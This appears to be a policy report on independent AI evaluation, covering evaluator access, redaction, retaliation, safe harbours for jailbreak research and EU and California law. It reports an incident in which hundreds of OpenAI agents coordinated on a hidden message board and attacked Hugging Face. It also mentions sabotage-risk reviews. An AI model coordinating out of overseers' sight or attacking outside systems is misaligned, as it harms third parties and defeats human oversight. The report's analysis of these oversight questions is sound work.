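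Developers mainly fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because the same few organisations work with several competing companies. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having the developer's staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but a small evaluator could lose much of its work, and developers would be harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a developer's tests takes money and computing power, and may need infrastructure that the company can't share securely.

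### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how these conditions work in practice. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a hidden board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

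OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. They pointed out gaps in what they had received, and OpenAI brought them back twice in August, for six days in all. On the last visit they got a more complete set of transcripts. They also learned that they had misread "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the agents' messages, as a stage in a joint project. It was part of an agent's name, and usually meant an agent that organised much of the work. A report based only on the first visit could have included that mistake.

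OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period officially began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

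OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the start of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This helps readers who trust the investigators tell whether a redaction removed a detail or a finding.

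The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. In a footnote, they say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions.

Their admission is the clearest evidence that even an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure. Outsiders can't tell how much that pressure softened the report. It didn't stop the investigators from publishing findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and it may have affected the tone more than the facts. A separate weakness is that the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine in a short time, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

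### Control of the text

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its two sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

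Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Reuters doesn't say which rule applies to Faculty, so readers of Faculty's first report may want to look for a statement about who approved it.

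OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms appear looser than those it had set a few months earlier. In June, METR (2026) said in a note on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post.

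A developer may want a say in the text for several reasons. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate one, since both companies are worth so much that a leak could be very costly. But readers may need information that a company considers secret to judge a risk. Publicity is another motive, and lawsuits may be too. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator's findings could become evidence in such a case.

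Controlling an evaluator's conclusions is different from controlling its evidence. Evaluators with close ties to Anthropic have published conclusions unfavorable to the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of the faults it found was that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

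METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

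Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a rival would like to know what speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could still state its conclusion, but readers can't check most of the best evidence for it. They have to rely on METR's reputation, much as they rely on FAR.AI's when it keeps its jailbreaks secret.

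One partial remedy is to let the evaluator judge the redactions. In March, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and METR reviewed both the argument and what Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026).

An outside review of redactions covers only material that the developer has formally redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that Anthropic hadn't published. METR didn't review whether leaving them out was appropriate. A developer may therefore withhold more evidence from a report with no redactions than from one with several.

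### Retaliation

A developer can retaliate against an evaluator by not inviting it back, without suing it or complaining in public. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Employees who help evaluators may also risk their jobs. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. thezvi reaches no conclusion on whether the firings were justified, but argues that they could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors. All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

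Evaluators depend less on a developer's goodwill when they can download the model. In its list of evaluations, METR describes its work on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships, and its work on DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public, as having no company involvement.

### Testers without a contract

Researchers can test a closed model through an ordinary account, but the developer's terms of service may forbid it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven large developers and found that none fully protected outside research. Their terms didn't let researchers jailbreak systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. A developer could suspend a researcher's account or threaten legal action. A suspension can harm even a researcher who isn't afraid of a lawsuit, because they may need the account for other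 work.

In March 2024, researchers asked developers for two promises, which they called safe harbours, in a proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and the technical one a promise not to suspend the researcher's account or restrict its use. To qualify, researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and follow rules for reporting weaknesses. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the accompanying letter.

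The technical promise is harder to keep, because a developer's software can't easily distinguish a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's. Under the proposal, independent third parties could help review applications in advance or consider appeals after a suspension. Advance approval would bring back some of the dependence on developers that the safe harbour is meant to remove, unless someone else decided who qualified.

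Researchers had some protection even then. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks if researchers properly disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Other companies protected only conventional security research, such as finding ways into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

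Researchers also asked for an exemption from an American copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the government didn't grant it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than these voluntary policies. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions similar to those in the 2024 proposal. These commitments cover only evaluators that the developer accepts under published criteria, not everyone with an account.

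In the United States, outside testers still depend mostly on each developer's own policy in 2026. Evaluators asked again in September for protection from retaliation, which suggests that they don't consider the problem solved.

### What the law requires

No law in force in the EU or California clearly requires a developer to have an outside party test its safeguards against jailbreaks. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

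| Rule | Status | What it requires on outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Adversarial testing of the most capable models, which the developer may do itself |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the Act | Outside evaluation of serious risks, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers must explain how they use outside evaluations |
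| California's SB 813 | Passed; state must act by January 2028 | The state will designate verification organisations |
| California's AB 1405 | Passed; main duties begin in January 2029 | Auditors must register and meet independence rules |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill in Congress | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Independent evaluation, with no method given |

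The EU code comes closest. A developer that signs the safety chapter must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risks, such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The developer can skip this if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The code lists red teaming as a possible method but doesn't require a jailbreak test, so an evaluator could focus on what the model can do. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

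SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a developer must address its use of third-party evaluations in its published safety framework, but could comply by explaining that it makes little use of them. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks. That protection is for a developer's employees, so it may not help an evaluator who loses access.

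SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger it, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

California's two September 2026 laws regulate evaluators more than developers. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from taking on an audit if they have a financial or business interest that could reasonably impair their independence.

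CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early version of the law on verification organisations, if an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The final version drops this presumption.

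The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 go further, though an auditor could examine a company's records without attacking its models. Congress is considering bills that would require audits, including the FRONTIER Act, but none has become law.

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September, and Trump has called it "morally binding". OpenAI says that under the accord it agreed to independent assessments of its "safety controls". These could well include tests of safeguards against jailbreaks, but the four assessments OpenAI has announced so far are about other things. The accord doesn't specify how the assessments should work.
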